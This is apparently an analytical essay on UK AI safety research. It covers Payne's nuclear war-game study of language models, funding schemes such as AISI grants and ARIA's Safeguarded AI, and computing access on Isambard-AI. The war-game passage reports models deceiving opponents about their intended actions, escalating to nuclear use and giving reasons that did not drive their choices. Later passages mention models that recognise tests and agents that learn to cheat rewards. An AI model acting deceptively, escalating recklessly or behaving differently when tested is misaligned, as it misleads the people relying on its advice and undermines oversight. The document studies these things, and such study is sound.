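The side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and the gain grew with the gap between the two sides' actions. A lead of five points won the game. Threats against cities earned much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon. Nuclear moves carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident, in which the simulation replaced the chosen action with one that was one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew that the change was accidental.

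Nine games had no deadline, apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. If nobody had won by then, the side with more territory won.

In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning a limited strike on a military target. In 76%, at least one side threatened the other's cities or went further. The table gives the figures for each model. Wins exclude games in which a model played against itself.

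| Model | Games reaching limited nuclear use or higher | Games reaching threats against cities or higher | Games reaching all-out war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The 95% figure may overstate how often a nuclear weapon was detonated. Payne counts every action from limited nuclear use upwards, and two of the actions above that level are threats against cities, not attacks. The paper mentions three occasions on which a state made such a threat without the nuclear use needed to give it full weight. Even so, the models clearly used nuclear weapons often.

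All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident after choosing lesser actions. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum post, criticises the rule that produced these accidents. At a 10% risk per move, a player who makes ten nuclear moves has a 65% chance of at least one accident. Accidents only ever made an attack worse, though real weapons and orders can also fail in ways that make an attack weaker.

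No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting positions, which happened 45 times. Nuclear moves, including warnings, led the opponent to de-escalate 25% of the time. Actual nuclear use did so 18% of the time according to the paper's main text, and 14% according to an appendix, where the sample is only 28 turns. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) and an article Payne wrote for King's both gave 25% as the rate for nuclear use.

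### What the models wrote

The models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning. Claude's pattern of deception was the most effective in games without a deadline. At low levels of conflict, its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. But 70% of its mid-level actions, such as nuclear tests or limited nuclear strikes, went further than it had announced. Its opponents could see this record but didn't adjust to it.

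GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. On the last turn of a contest over minerals, it wrote that it was behind and that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then used a nuclear weapon and won.

In another game, GPT-5.2 proposed several nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", but an accident turned them into all-out war. An official who approved that plan without judging it might find the wording reassuring. To judge it, the official would have to ask whether the enemy would see several nuclear explosions as limited.

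Gemini had learned to predict restraint from GPT-5.2. In one game it wrote that its opponent's false alarms might hide a real attack, but it predicted only a threat and lost. At least one accidental escalation occurred in 18 of the 21 games, but no model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been an accident. The models tended to treat each other's accidents as deliberate.

It is hard to know how far this reasoning explains the moves. The models wrote their assessments before choosing, and Claude's stated refusal to go beyond threats against cities matched its moves. But GPT-5.2 often described its worsening position accurately and then did little about it. In experiments at Imperial, Freedman and Toni also found that the reason a model gives for a choice is often not the one that mattered most.

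Some of the writing may simply reflect the models' instructions. Gemini wrote that its image of "unpredictable bravado" was a deliberate tool, and Payne compares this to Richard Nixon's "madman" strategy of seeming irrational. But the instructions already described that country's leader as unpredictable, cunning and given to bravado.

### How much of this is the game?

The scoring gave the models a good reason to escalate. A player who made a concession while the other side attacked would normally lose territory, which decided the winner. Nuclear war destroyed armies, but civilian deaths did not affect the score, so sparing civilians did not help a player win.

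Some instructions went further. In one deadline scenario, they warned of an imminent nuclear attack and told the models that "Success requires decisive nuclear action". In another, they said the enemy meant to overthrow the government and that all options must be considered. The three all-out wars took place in these two scenarios.

This also makes it hard to isolate the effect of deadlines, as Payne acknowledges, because the games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without. GPT-5.2's change in results also rests on few games. If deadlines made no difference, a split as lopsided as no wins in four games and six in eight would still occur about 6% of the time. GPT-5.2 also faced Claude, the overall winner, in three of its four games without a deadline but only three of its eight with one. Its greater use of nuclear weapons under a deadline is harder to attribute to chance,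 though the different scenarios could still explain it.

Payne responds to the criticism that the Cold War setting primed the models by pointing out that each model played both countries in much the same style. The same instructions also produced very different styles across the three models. An earlier study by Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros of nearly 32,000 decisions in the Prisoner's Dilemma found similar differences between the companies' models. Payne adds that a recognisable setting lets models use what they have learned about real crises.

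That is decent evidence that the models differ. It doesn't show how violent they would be under other rules, because a game that rewards escalation could make all three more violent, by different amounts.

Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, got a different result in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026). Their AI players faced a border crisis between two nuclear powers, and could write any move they liked and set their own aims. The players found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

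League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and can't say whether their results differed from Payne's because of the players' aims or because players could write their own moves. They propose running a few hundred games with one model and one crisis. Some games would offer a menu of moves and others would let players write their own. In each group, half the players would receive a goal and half would set their own. The experiment would be inexpensive and would do much to separate the two effects.

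If goals turn out to be the cause, that would not be very reassuring, because armed forces routinely give their staff objectives and deadlines. An officer who asked a model how to retake a town by Friday would be giving it an objective and a deadline, two features of the games that ended worst.

A third explanation is the text the models were trained on. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that the classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials discuss their doubts in private. A model trained on public texts would learn the threats and miss most of the doubts. They suggest that strategists should write more about how to accept defeat when the alternative is nuclear war. *Don't Want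 Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that all of Payne's games were in English and investigates whether models show more restraint in other languages.

### From a text game to a command system

In earlier war games, language models also tended to escalate. In a 2024 experiment, all five models tested were willing to recommend nuclear weapons, according to Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em*. GPT-4's reasoning included the words "We have it! Let's use it." The newer models in Payne's study gave far more sophisticated reasons, but they didn't avoid nuclear use.

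Payne had no human players to compare with the models, as skyresearch points out, so the study can't show that people would have done better under the same rules. No leader has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that record isn't an equivalent comparison because real leaders weren't playing for territory points. In another 2024 study, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national security experts and several language models the same crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario strongly affected their responses.

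Panda and Reddie accept that the study reveals something about language models, but not that such games can show how people would behave in a crisis. They think AI would be more useful for writing scenarios and helping human players. Payne is more hopeful. He thinks researchers could use models to explore crises cheaply once they know where the models reason like people and where they don't. That would be hard to establish for nuclear war, since there are no real cases to check against.

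Real command systems also differ from the game. A model would probably advise a staff who have secret information, can consult lawyers and allies, and would not choose from a list of 30 actions. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne agrees that nobody is handing nuclear codes to ChatGPT. He is more concerned about models that advise human strategists, and about combat decisions at lower levels, where he expects armed forces to use AI soon.

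For that purpose, the most useful finding is how much the models' behaviour changed with the circumstances. A ministry that tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have thought it cautious, perhaps too cautious. The exact rates of nuclear use matter less, because they come from games under one set of rules, played by models that their makers have since surpassed. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends the tests to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, which may give future models a chance to show restraint as well as aggression.

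### GCHQ's centre in Manchester

Many of the people who would know how real systems behave work in secret. In November 2026 GCHQ, the government's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, launched a research centre with universities in Greater Manchester. It will study how people and AI can work together, with applications to national security and to work in general, according to the University of Manchester's *GCHQ and Greater Manchester universities launch major new human-AI research centre*. The centre is an obvious place to study the difference between approving a machine's advice and judging it.

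The University of Manchester's *Research Fellowship in Human AI-Teaming* (2026), an advertisement from that August, is one example of work for a security sponsor. It offered up to three government-supported fellowships, hosted jointly with Manchester Metropolitan University and the University of Salford. The posts pay £37,694 to £46,049 and run at first until March 2028. The advertisement doesn't mention the centre, whose terms may be different.

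Applicants propose their own research on human–AI collaboration, but must revise it with officials to fit government priorities. Fellows can publish in academic journals if the government sponsor approves, and some of their work may be classified. They need security clearance, which can restrict their travel, and the university can dismiss a fellow who loses it.

Academics have argued about such arrangements for years. GCHQ has worked with mathematicians at the University of Bristol since 2005 through the Heilbronn Institute, whose fellows spend half their time on its classified research and half on their own. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of electronic surveillance in 2013, the Edinburgh mathematician Tom Leinster urged colleagues to consider refusing to work for GCHQ. He objected mainly to what the agency did with the mathematics. Control over publication is an additional problem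 for safety research, because other people need to know when a system fails.

A sponsor that decides which studies are published can distort the public evidence even when every study is sound. Suppose researchers carry out 20 sound studies of an AI tool, and half of them find serious faults. The sponsor clears all ten favourable studies for publication but only five of the others, because the rest would show an enemy how to exploit the tool. Outsiders then see 15 studies, two-thirds of them favourable. Even if each decision to withhold a study were reasonable, the published studies would make the tool look better than it is.

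The case for accepting the money is that outsiders can't study how analysts use AI on secret material. Watching them do so could reveal problems that no text game would, and the agency could correct those problems even if nobody else read the results. League and Dawson, who work at a government laboratory, consider access to classified information and senior leaders crucial for this kind of research. The Manchester advertisement also discloses its conditions, so applicants can decide whether to accept them.

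Payne's study shows what open research can do without that access. Skyresearch estimates that the language models cost about $26 to $29 to run, so he hardly needed a sponsor. He published his rules, instructions and code, and his critics used them to find most of the weaknesses described above. He isn't a complete outsider, since he has advised the British and American governments, and skyresearch complains that the paper has no funding statement. But anyone who doubts his conclusions can change the scoring and run the games again.

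Universities that take security money could protect some of this openness with contracts that limit the sponsor's objections to specific secrets, set a deadline for raising them, and let the university publish the number of papers the sponsor blocks each year. In the example of the 20 studies, readers would then at least know that five were missing.

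## What UKRI and AISI money pays for

Most safety researchers at these universities depend on civilian funding, which seldom requires security clearance but is always temporary. A one-year grant can pay for a good study, but the researcher may then leave for a company, and the university has to start again with someone new.

Funders and researchers disagree about whether public money is building anything that lasts. In a November 2026 UKRI announcement, Charlotte Deane, who runs EPSRC and UKRI's AI programme, described a "long-term commitment to AI" that builds on sustained investment. Geoffrey Irving was AISI's chief scientist and worked on alignment with the team that ran its largest grant scheme. In 2026 he and several colleagues founded a non-profit, Resolution, because they think alignment needs many good researchers working closely together. If superintelligence is a few years away,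 groups that share ideas only every six months won't have many chances to learn from one another.

Irving and his co-founders were writing about the whole field. British public money funds both six-year laboratories and one-year studies, but the long commitments have mostly gone to building AI, applying it or studying its social effects. Grants specifically for keeping advanced models under control are much shorter.

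### Thirteen grants for a year

AISI's first scheme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, focused mainly on how well society copes with AI. More than 300 teams applied, according to UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*. Outside reviewers cut the list to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI chose 20 for grants of up to £200,000 over 12 months.

UK universities outside Oxford and Cambridge led 13 of the 20 projects. Oxford led three and Cambridge one. The other three went to the Turing, the Health and Safety Executive's research centre and Newton's Tree, a health technology company.

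| Lead university | Subject |
|---|---|
| Coventry | Artificial training data for self-driving vehicles |
| East Anglia | Resilience and accountability in AI |
| Edinburgh | Agents in competitive and cooperative games |
| Edinburgh | An AI guide for investment strategies |
| Glasgow | AI in wearable devices |
| Imperial | Running AI models without exposing private data |
| King's College London | Cooperation in groups of agents |
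| King's College London | Skills for working safely with AI-controlled machines |
| Leeds | Agents in telecoms networks |
| Nottingham | Investigating and learning from AI safety incidents |
| Queen Mary | AI risks in the workplace |
| Southampton | AI that works out where a photograph was taken |
| Ulster | AI agents in judicial decisions |

A count by lead university leaves out some partners. UCL led none of the projects, for example, but Jack Stilgoe of UCL works on the Southampton one.

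At £200,000 each, the 13 grants would come to £2.6 million. The Manchester security fellowships pay about £42,000 a year on average, and employer pension and national insurance contributions bring that to about £54,000. If overheads such as buildings and administration cost about as much again, a university needs roughly £110,000 to employ a researcher for a year. On that estimate, £2.6 million would pay for about 24 researchers for one year, or fewer than two per project, with nothing left for professors' time or equipment.

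AISI called these "seed grants", so it is fair to ask whether they led to further work. Yali Du's group at King's has since gone from studying pairs of agents to studying hundreds. The grant may well have helped, but a group with a permanent academic and a clear subject would probably have continued in some form without it. AISI also called this round Phase 1, which suggested that more would follow, but its grants page lists only the original 20 projects.

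Short projects can produce work that remains useful even if the group breaks up. At Nottingham, Carl Macrae is designing a process for investigating AI safety incidents. A year may be enough to design one, and a regulator could then use it for decades, much as aviation authorities still use methods that earlier accident investigators developed. The grant can't guarantee that a regulator will adopt it.

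### Rules that suit an existing team

AISI's second large scheme, the Alignment Project, offered bigger grants, but its rules still favoured people who already had a team. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends project lengths of four to six months for projects that AISI funds directly, and six to 24 months for the programme as a whole. The grants do not pay for equipment meant mainly for use after the project. They also do not pay for training, because AISI expects teams to have the skills they need. They can pay for a doctoral student's work on the project but not for a full four-year PhD. The university receives the money monthly in arrears, and the agreement ends if the lead researcher moves to another university.

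One applicant pointed out that starting within two weeks of the funding decision left no time to recruit anyone, and that any delay in hiring would shorten the research. AISI replied that teams could include recruitment in their timetable and that it would accept a later start where necessary.

If hiring takes three months, a two-year project still has 21 months left, but a six-month project has only three. The researcher also has to start looking for another job before the contract ends. The shortest grants are therefore most useful to a professor who already employs a suitable researcher whose contract is about to run out, and of little use to a lecturer who wants to start a group.

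There are reasonable arguments for these rules. Under a four-year plan written in 2025, most of the money might have gone to questions that no longer mattered. The scheme also pays all of a project's eligible costs, while UKRI usually pays 80% of the full cost and the university covers the rest. Shortlisted applicants worked with an AISI researcher for about three weeks to improve their proposals, and successful ones typically have monthly calls with that person. This support may be as useful to an academic new to alignment as a training budget.

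### The Alignment Project's missing second round

The Alignment Project began in July 2025 with £15 million, a lot of money for the field at the time. *Transformer*, a publication about AI policy, estimated in "UK launches £15 million AI alignment project" that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder, had spent about $12 million (roughly £9 million) on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before.

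By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The average grant was about £450,000, enough for two researchers for two years on the estimate above. Some grants support more people. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026) says that one grant fully supports five researchers for two years to study whether models can tell when someone is testing them.

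Those five researchers work in Germany. The 60 projects are spread over eight countries, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*. Xiaowei Huang's work on rare failures at Liverpool is one of the British ones. But all three projects that AISI described in its announcement have leaders in North America:

- LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them.
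- Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could control AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget.
- Physicists at Stanford are trying to make the results of training more predictable.

Stanford researchers lead at least two more, as Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* shows.

Funding researchers abroad is sensible for someone who mainly wants alignment solved. A proof from Stanford protects people in Leeds as well as one from Leeds would, and AISI could choose from a much larger pool of ideas. But only part of the £27 million goes to British universities, so someone who wants lasting research groups in Britain can't count all of it toward that goal.

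Some of the money is private. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and the other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money pays for more projects but does not influence how AISI selects them. That is plausible, since AISI already had a long list of good proposals. But AISI also tests these companies' models, so it would help if AISI published which backer pays for which project.

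AISI promised in February to open a second round in the summer, and in March UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* still said that applicants should expect it. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was "unlikely" in 2026, though AISI expected to run further academic grant programmes. AISI does not appear to have launched a replacement by early December. The extra £120 million that the government promised AISI in October could pay for one.

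The scheme had also lost some of the people who ran it. Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau of AISI's alignment team joined Irving at Resolution, which will have its largest office in Berkeley, California, and some researchers in London. Resolution doesn't link their departure to the cancelled round, and AISI may have had other reasons for cancelling it. But their departure shows how much a programme can depend on a few specialists whom other employers want.

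Resolution can afford to compete for researchers. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given it $160 million (about £120 million), more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project. Its pay is "well above nonprofit and academic norms", according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. A university that hires a researcher on a one-year contract at £42,000 will find it hard to keep them.

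Resolution doesn't currently plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring, and its founders worry that this may reduce opportunities for them. Universities are the obvious place for those people to learn, but the AISI grants don't pay for a full doctorate. UKRI's doctoral centres do, although new graduates who want to stay in a university then have to find a job, often on one of these short grants.

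### Two laboratories for new kinds of AI

The two laboratories that EPSRC announced in June 2026 come closer to what Irving and his colleagues want, because they bring researchers together for six years. David Barber of UCL leads Science of Fundamental AI Research (SOFAIR), with Cambridge, Oxford and Edinburgh as partners. Jakob Foerster of Oxford leads British Open-ended Learning and Discovery (BOLD), which also includes Imperial and UCL.

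EPSRC first planned to fund a single laboratory with £40 million. It then decided on two that will share up to £60 million, according to UKRI. An equal split would give each laboratory up to £30 million over six years, or £5 million a year. That annual amount is nearly twice what all 13 Systemic Safety grants could have cost in total.

Only about £8 million for each laboratory is certain, however. UKRI planned to assess both in autumn 2026 before releasing the remaining £44 million, and it does not appear to have published the result by early December. An assessment after a few months can do little more than check that the plans are good.

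Each laboratory has £2 million for at least ten doctoral students, or up to £200,000 per student. AISI's largest Systemic Safety grants were also £200,000, but each had to pay for an entire project. A doctoral student usually stays for three or four years and can then train others. BOLD is also hiring senior fellows and combining five existing research groups, including Tim Rocktäschel's DARK Lab at UCL, into what the University of Oxford calls "a single lab". It aims to take on questions too large for one professor's group. This looks like a much better way to build lasting research groups than anything AISI has offered universities.

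It is harder to say how much of the money is for safety. Foerster says BOLD's methods should be "better aligned with human needs" and help secure Britain's "sovereign capability", its ability to make AI without depending on foreign companies. Barber wants SOFAIR to produce a new generation of open-source models and says current systems still give inaccurate answers. In its announcement, UKRI mentions health care, small businesses and the global AI race, but gives no budget line for safety.

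SOFAIR may well still be useful for safety. Barber points out that today's systems often have very similar designs. A hospital that uses one model to check another gains little if both make the same mistakes, so a model built on different principles could be a better check. Open models would also help interpretability researchers, who need the weights. But anyone can download an open model and remove its safeguards, which matters more as the model becomes more capable.

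BOLD has a weaker claim to be safety research. The arguments for and against counting open-ended learning as safety research apply to it. If BOLD succeeds, it could also create new work for safety researchers. Lomuscio's verifiers, for instance, rely on the mathematics of today's networks and might not work on a system that learns in a fundamentally different way.

Even a tenth of the £60 million would be £6 million, more than twice the maximum for the 13 grants, so a small safety requirement in the laboratories' agreements could make a large difference. UKRI could ask each laboratory to spend a stated share of its funding on testing its own systems and to report the results, and the autumn assessment was a natural time to do so.

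### Proofs about machines and the world around them

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body separate from UKRI, funds ambitious research with a high risk of failure. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme backs researchers who want mathematical proof, and aims to have AI agents help model and verify important systems, including physical ones.

The idea is to write a mathematical description of how the relevant part of the world behaves, which ARIA calls a world model, and a precise statement of what must not happen. An AI system must then supply a certificate, which is a proof that its controller meets this requirement in the world model. A simple program can check the proof and would reject a bad one, so people don't have to trust the AI system that produced it.

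One kind of certificate, the supermartingale, shows how this can work when chance is involved. Suppose every possible state of a machine has a danger score V of zero or more, and every unsafe state scores at least 1. The certificate shows that, from any state x, the average score after the next step is no higher than the score now:

E[V(next state)] ≤ V(x).

If the machine starts with a score of 0.01, its chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1%, however long it runs, because a larger chance would require the average score to rise above 0.01 at some point. A checker only has to examine single steps, but the result covers the whole run. Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham leads a project to extend certificates like this to more complicated requirements.

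ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least seven projects with leaders at UK universities outside Oxford and Cambridge in the programme's theory strand alone. UCL has two, Edinburgh, York, Bristol and Birmingham have one each, and Southampton, Heriot-Watt and Strathclyde share the seventh. Both UCL projects and the Edinburgh one have closed, though they may have finished on schedule. The other four are active.

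Radu Calinescu leads the York project on verifying systems that involve chance. Like Sarvapali Ramchurn of Responsible AI UK, he earlier led part of the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme. Both professors have kept winning grants as programmes change, which gives the work some continuity. But each change puts the jobs of junior researchers at risk, and they often know the most about the code and experiments.

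Safeguarded AI gives university logicians a problem that matters well beyond their own field. Its main weakness is that a certificate is only as reliable as the world model. Lomuscio and his colleagues had to simplify the physics of balancing a pole, and a power grid with thousands of human customers is far harder to describe. The 1% in the example means nothing if a score leaves out a failure that later happens.

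### Which kinds of safety research benefit

The four programmes favour different ideas of safety.

| Programme | Money | Length of support | Work it mostly favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | Up to £4 million | 12 months | Responsible AI and assurance |
| Alignment Project | £27 million, partly private | Usually 6 to 24 months | Theory and experiments on controlling advanced models |
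| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Varies by project | Mathematical proof |
| SOFAIR and BOLD | Up to £60 million | Six years | New kinds of AI |

The classification in the last column is a judgement, since many projects fit more than one description. BRAID and Responsible AI UK, which together have nearly £47 million, also fund responsible AI research. A philosopher at Edinburgh may therefore have had steadier support in recent years than a colleague in informatics who tests language models for deception.

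Researchers who study explanations or strategy have no large programme of their own here. A bank supports Toni's chair, and Payne's war games were cheap to run. But scholars still have to be paid, and work without its own budget depends on universities continuing to employ people who happen to be interested in it.

UKRI's newest fellowships show where its general AI money tends to go. In November it gave more than £39 million to 20 Turing AI Fellows, or nearly £2 million each. One at King's will use AI to improve measurements of neutrinos, which could help monitor nuclear reactors, and one at the London School of Economics will study a million handwritten wills. Jocelyn Monroe at Oxford has the clearest link to AI safety of the fellows UKRI describes. She will use the search for dark matter to develop more trustworthy ways of spotting extremely rare events. Deane's long-term commitment is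 to AI in general, and a university can't assume it extends to AI safety.

### Finding out what lasts

Neither side can settle the argument with totals, because £1 million spent on ten one-year contracts looks the same in a budget as £1 million spent on two five-year ones. The funder could produce more useful figures by recording who was employed on each grant, for how long, and where they were one year and three years after the grant ended.

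It should record separately whether they still work on safety and whether they are still at the university. A researcher who moves from King's to AISI, for example, has left the university but still works on safety. The former doctoral students on the DARK Lab's list all went to AISI or to companies. That could count as a failure if the aim is to build lasting university groups, or as a success if the aim is to get skilled people into the places that build and test frontier models.

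These figures would still not show what the grants caused. The AI Security Institute (AISI) asks applicants to its Challenge Fund for research that would not happen without the money, but every applicant has a reason to claim that theirs wouldn't. A better test would be to follow the teams that AISI shortlisted but didn't fund. There were 62 for the Systemic Safety grants and 41 for the Alignment Project.

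Suppose that three years later 12 of the 20 Systemic Safety winners (60%) still had a group working on safety, compared with 25 of the 62 unsuccessful teams (40%). With so few teams, the margin of error on that 20-point difference would be about 25 percentage points either way, so it could be due to chance. If the Alignment Project showed the same pattern, the combined figures would cover 80 winners and 103 unsuccessful teams. The margin would fall to about 14 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

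The winners may also have been stronger from the start, so AISI should compare teams whose proposals received similar scores. With fewer teams to compare, the margin of error would be wider, and a reliable answer might take several more funding rounds. Collecting the data would cost little, because AISI already requires a final report from each Alignment Project team and could add a question about what happened to the staff.

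## Whether universities have enough computing power: Isambard-AI and Nvidia's pledge

Universities that keep their staff still need computers for them to run models on. Companies train frontier models on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, far more than any university owns. Pessimists conclude that academics can only study small or old models, and so learn little about the systems that could do the most harm. Optimists reply that most safety research needs far less computing power than training a frontier model, and that Britain now has a public machine big enough for nearly all safety research.

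### A supercomputer in Bristol

That machine is Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol. The government announced £225 million for it in 2023, and it opened in July 2025. According to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*, it has 5,448 Nvidia chips and ranked 11th in the world in November 2025. Each group of four chips has about 864 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with 400 billion weights at the usual two bytes per weight.

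Isambard-AI is the most powerful machine in the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the government's set of supercomputers for AI research. The other is Zenith at Cambridge, which uses chips from Nvidia's rival AMD. The government will have put more than £350 million into the two by 2030, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, and plans to expand AIRR at least twentyfold by then. In its guidance, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, the government acknowledges an "acute under-provision" of public computing for AI researchers.

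### Who gets the time

The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS) runs Isambard-AI but doesn't choose its users. Most researchers apply for time through UKRI, which measures it in GPU-hours, here called chip-hours (one chip used for one hour). BriCS's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists three ways to apply.

| Route | Who it is for | Chip-hours | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in universities, companies and other organisations | Up to 10,000 | 3 months |
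| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | Up to 20,000 | 3 months |
| AI Open Access | Projects in the government's priority areas for science | 50,000 to 1,400,000 | 6 or 12 months |

Applying to Gateway is fairly easy. One official reviews each application, and successful applicants can expect to start about a month after applying. UKRI sorts applications into three tiers and gives computing time to the top tier first. If there isn't enough, it allocates time partly by lottery, with priority for new users. The suggested topics include resistance to attack, clear explanations and bias, so Imperial's verification and explanation groups would fit well. Applicants also have to show how their project supports government priorities, such as the industrial strategy.

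Larger safety projects have a harder time getting computing power. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* lists materials science, nuclear fusion, medicine, engineering biology, quantum technologies and AI-driven discovery as the areas for AI Open Access. It doesn't list safety, though a safety team might qualify under AI-driven discovery. An earlier route for new algorithms, which offered up to 150,000 chip-hours, closed in January 2026. Gateway users can request 50% more, for a total of 15,000 chip-hours, but they can't split a large project into several applications because each one has to stand alone. An academic who needs 30,000 chip-hours to study deception therefore has no obvious place to apply.

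Other users have their own shares. The government's Sovereign AI fund gives start-ups dedicated access, and *The Isambards* (Williams, 2025) reports that Bristol had 5% for its own staff in June 2025. AISI's share is harder to find. In 2023 the government promised priority access to the Frontier AI Taskforce, which became AISI, but BriCS's *Applying for Access* doesn't mention AISI among the ways to get time. If AISI used a tenth of the machine, other users would have about 4.8 million fewer chip-hours a year, enough for 477 full Gateway awards.

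There is little public evidence yet of what Isambard-AI has done for safety. The University of Bristol mentions research on training secure AI agents and how easily someone can corrupt them, and a project that looks for skin-tone bias in apps that detect skin cancer. It gives no results for either.

### What the machine could train

Isambard-AI's advertised speed is more than 21 exaflops, or 21 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, which comes to nearly 4 × 10¹⁵ per chip. STFC's *Isambard-AI* specifies that this is for 8-bit numbers, which are very short. The figure also assumes that the chips can skip half the multiplications. With the 16-bit numbers that developers commonly use for training, and no skipping, each chip manages about 10¹⁵. Chips also spend much of their time waiting for data, so a realistic estimate is 40% of that. In a day, the whole machine could then perform

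5,448 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 1.9 × 10²³ operations.

Training a language model takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word). Two produce the model's prediction, and four calculate how to adjust the weight. Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, takes the same number of operations per token but uses far fewer tokens. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on a billion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁹ = 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 290 chip-hours.

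| Job | Chip-hours | Time on the whole of Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding features in one layer of a model with 8 billion weights | 13 | 9 seconds |
| Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights | 290 | 3 minutes |
| Training a model with 6.9 billion weights from scratch | 16,000 | 3 hours |
| Training DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2.8 million | 3 weeks |
| Training GPT-4 (2023) | 15 million | 16 weeks |
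| Training Grok 4 (2025) | 350 million | 7 years |

The first row assumes a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features and a billion tokens of text. DeepSeek published its own figure, which is for similar chips. The GPT-4 and Grok 4 rows use estimates of 2.1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁶ operations from the research organisation Epoch AI. All the rows leave out failed attempts, which can easily multiply the computing power a real project needs.

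A month on the whole of Isambard-AI would provide only about 1% of the computing that went into Grok 4, and developers have built much larger computers since. No British university is going to train a frontier model on it. But a single Gateway award would cover 34 of the fine-tuning runs in the table, or several hundred of the feature searches. Researchers can do this work on any model whose weights they can download, including some very large ones, so they are not limited to small, old models.

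Some safety work needs hardly any computing power. Durand and colleagues ran their proofs about traffic signs on a laptop, and Payne's nuclear war games cost less than $30. The scarce resource in the recheck of MMLU was experts' time.

The pessimists have a better case on research into how training makes a model safe or dangerous. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, from AISI, the non-profit EleutherAI and elsewhere, trained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens, after filtering out material that could help someone make a biological weapon. Getting weapons advice from the filtered models was much harder than from models with earlier safeguards, even after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material. The filtered models could still use such information if it was in the prompt. This experiment required training new models rather than questioning a finished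 chatbot. Training one such model would take about 16,000 chip-hours, slightly more than the Gateway limit, and a fair comparison needs at least two.

Reinforcement learning for agents also takes a lot of computing power. If each attempt at a task occupies one chip for ten minutes, 100,000 attempts take nearly 17,000 chip-hours. A researcher who wants to know which rewards teach an agent to cheat would have to repeat the training for each reward.

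Some behaviour may also appear only in very capable models. For example, a model can't behave better during tests unless it can recognise that it is being tested, so consistent behaviour in a weak model is poor evidence about a strong one. Researchers can study this behaviour in an open model only if that model can already recognise tests.

### Models that stay on company servers

More chips would not help interpretability researchers study the leading closed models. Users send text to the company's computers and get text back, but the company does not release the weights, so researchers cannot run these models on Isambard-AI.

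Working out the weights from a model's answers isn't practical either. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20 by sending carefully chosen queries, but the method doesn't recover the other layers, and companies then changed their services to make it harder. A university could train its own model to imitate a closed model's answers, but the copy would have different weights and might produce the same answers in a different way.

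Companies have commercial reasons for keeping model weights secret, and a decent safety reason, since anyone who obtained them could remove the safeguards. One compromise is for researchers to send their code to the company, which runs it on the model and returns only the results. Someone at Edinburgh could then use a frontier model to test a method for detecting deception without having a copy of the model. The company could still refuse an awkward experiment, so the arrangement would need rules about which requests the company must accept.

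AISI tests some models before release under agreements with their developers. *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026) mentions a recent agreement with OpenAI. Such access has to be negotiated, and a university has much less to bargain with than a government.

### Nvidia's $250 million

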